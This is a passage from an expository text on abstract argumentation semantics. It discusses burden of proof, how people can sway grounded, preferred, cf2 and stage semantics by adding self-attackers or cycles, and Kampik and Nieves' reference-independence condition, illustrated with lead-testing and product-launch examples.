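Whoever assigns the burden must judge who should suffer if the company gets it wrong. The company suffers from false alarms if it must disclose every result that it cannot refute, and residents bear the risk of lead if it may withhold every result that someone has questioned. A semantics with several extensions allows the burden to affect the result. Grounded semantics always has exactly one extension, so under this method the burden never changes its result.

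Kampik and colleagues, who implemented their method as an extension of an open-source argumentation library, recommend using it with SCF2 or a simpler version of stage semantics that ignores self-attackers. They consider preferred semantics too sceptical in most cases. Weak admissibility may suit users who want to remain sceptical about odd cycles, but it accepts nothing in a bare ring of three. If the ring consists of three remedies and only one carries no burden, their method selects that remedy under cf2, while weak admissibility still accepts none. They still think cf2 itself probably has no good use, because it handles self-attackers and rings of six poorly.

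Placing a burden on an argument can also strengthen a bad objection to it. Kampik and colleagues criticise an earlier model, based on grounded semantics, with a graph that fits the museum example. The notice attacks itself and the clock, and the clock attacks the argument that the noon tour has not left. If the argument from the clock carries the burden, the earlier model rejects that argument because the notice attacks it. The visitor then concludes that the tour has not left, although the only evidence against the clock is a notice that also attacks itself.

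### Adding arguments to change the decision

If doubt triggers the default, anyone who prefers the default can bring it about by creating doubt. Suppose nobody has questioned the laboratory, so the manager accepts s under every semantics. An official who wants the company to stay silent then sends her a note saying that both the laboratory and the note itself are unreliable. This is Graph 1, with s as the target. A company that discloses only what it accepts will now stay silent under grounded or preferred semantics, but it will still accept s under stage, cf2 or weakly preferred semantics.

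If disclosing (s) and waiting (w) are tied, the official can use the structure of Graph 5 instead. He adds a self-attacker that w attacks, which breaks the tie in favor of w under stable and stage semantics without his having to argue against disclosure. Kampik and Nieves (2019), in *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, use a version in which the self-attacker also attacks w. That version also works under stage2.

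Under cf2 and weakly preferred semantics, the tie remains. Gaggl and Woltran state that cf2 prevents self-defeating arguments from influencing which other arguments an agent accepts. This is true of a self-attacker that forms a component by itself, but not of one that completes a cycle, as the liar's argument does in the recorder example. The official could use such a self-attacker to make waiting an option again under cf2, even if s had defeated it.

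Longer cycles can help someone who wants to get rid of an objection. Suppose the company's lawyer writes a memo saying that the result is confidential and that nobody should rely on the trade association's statements. Let o be the memo's argument. Nothing attacks o, and o attacks s, so the manager rejects s under every semantics.

A colleague who wants disclosure now adds two arguments. Argument y is that the lawyer is unreliable, because an outside adviser says so. Argument x is that the adviser is unreliable, because the trade association says so. The attacks are o→x→y→o. The table compares the cycle's effect on s with that of two simpler replies to the memo.

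| Reply to the memo | Grounded | Preferred | cf2 | Weakly preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| y and o attack each other | undecided | in one of two extensions | in one of two extensions | in one of two extensions |
| o→x→y→o | undecided | undecided | in two of three extensions | accepted |
| y attacks o, and nothing attacks y | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |

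Under weakly preferred semantics, the adviser's criticism works as well when the trade association discredits the adviser as when nobody does. It also works better than a criticism that ties with the memo. The colleague therefore gains by bringing in a source who discredits his own adviser, as long as the memo discredits that source.

Under preferred semantics, the colleague can only move the memo from rejected to undecided. That is enough if the company discloses everything it has no accepted reason to withhold, but not if it discloses only what it accepts. An independent argument against the adviser would get the memo accepted under all four semantics, but it may come after the company has published the result.

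The official can block s in similar ways. Under cf2, he can find three critics who all attack s and discredit one another in a ring. Every extension then rejects s, as it rejects d in Graph 4. These critics have no effect on s under weakly preferred semantics, but there he needs only two critics who attack s and contradict each other. Each can defend itself against the other, so every extension contains one of them and s is rejected.

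### Do choices stay consistent?

Kampik and Nieves judge semantics by a standard from economics. A decision-maker is *reference independent* if adding options she does not choose never changes her choice among the original ones. People often fail to meet this standard. In a study that Kampik and Nieves describe, a grocery shop sold two brands of baked beans, and the cheaper brand had 19% of sales. The shop then added a smaller can of the cheaper brand at the same price as its normal can. Hardly anyone bought the small can, but the brand's share rose to 33%.

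To apply this to arguments, Kampik and Nieves treat accepting a set of arguments as preferring it to every other set the agent could have accepted. They then add new arguments without changing the attacks between the old ones. If the agent accepts none of the new arguments, its choice among the old ones should stay the same.

No reasonable semantics can guarantee this for every pair of old and new extensions, because a tie already lets an agent switch sides. They therefore study a weaker condition, which requires that for every extension E of the original framework, the larger framework has an extension that either equals E or contains a new argument.

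Suppose a attacks b, so the agent accepts a. A new argument c then completes the ring a→b→c→a. Under grounded, preferred and semi-stable semantics, the agent now accepts nothing. It has given up a without accepting c, which violates the condition. Weak admissibility fails for the same reason. Stage and stage2 semantics satisfy the condition here, because {a} is still an extension, but fail when a self-attacker breaks a tie. Of the semantics evaluated, only cf2 and naive sets always satisfy the condition. An agent that accepts only the arguments common to all cf2 extensions still violates it, because the ring's three extensions share no arguments.

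One of their examples has the same structure as the manager's decision. A consultant sees no reason against launching a product and recommends the launch. She then collects three arguments from several managers. These arguments attack one another in a cycle, and one of them also attacks the launch. Under preferred semantics she withdraws her recommendation, although she accepts none of the three arguments. Under stage semantics she can keep it by choosing one of the two extensions that contain the launch.

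It is debatable whether withdrawing the recommendation is irrational. Kampik and Nieves do not distinguish between rejected and undecided arguments, so they treat suspending judgement as a preference for the empty set. But on a question of fact, an unresolved objection can be a good reason for doubt, and an agent that stops believing something has not reversed a preference. Their approach makes more sense for actions, where "we do not want to be undecided", as Kampik (2020) writes in slides for a doctoral session. Kampik and Nieves also accept that new options can carry information about old ones, and do not claim that every application should enforce their principle.

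The condition is also easy to satisfy by accident. Suppose the managers add an undisputed fact unrelated to the launch, such as the date of the next board meeting. Under preferred semantics, the consultant accepts this fact and still drops the launch. The condition holds because her new extension contains a new argument.

For cf2, the condition guarantees only that a consistent extension exists, so the agent still has to choose it. In the ring a→b→c→a, {a} and {b} are both extensions. An agent that accepted a and now picks {b} has reversed its choice without accepting the new argument c. To avoid this, it has to remember its earlier choice.

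Kampik, Nieves and Gabbay (2022), in *Ensuring reference independence and cautious monotony in abstract argumentation*, use this to select an extension that fits earlier choices. Their method works for semantics that satisfy the weaker condition and some other simple principles. They also propose two methods that work for any semantics by changing the framework, but the changes may have to be extensive.

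In their 2019 paper, Kampik and Nieves trace the problem to cycles, odd and even. If a attacks b and two new arguments complete a cycle of four, a sceptical agent gives up a, as it does in a cycle of three. They show that most of the semantics they study satisfy the condition if the new arguments create no cycles and no existing cycle leads to them. They concede that avoiding cycles is often impractical.

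An agent can still treat new cycles as a warning sign. Suppose a water company has decided to fit filters and to warn schools, and both decisions count against doing nothing. An adviser offers three new proposals and says that they only widen the choice. But the proposals attack one another in a cycle, and one of them also attacks the plan to warn schools. Under preferred semantics, the company keeps the filters but drops the plan to warn schools, even though it accepts none of the new proposals.

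Kampik and Nieves suggest that an agent in this position should check whether the additions create a cycle, and then whether its earlier choices still stand. If those choices no longer stand, the agent can keep its original decision. The check does not show whether the adviser meant to deceive anyone. If the manager had already decided to disclose the result, the three reports on her desk would trigger the same warning, even though the auditor may be right about the laboratory.
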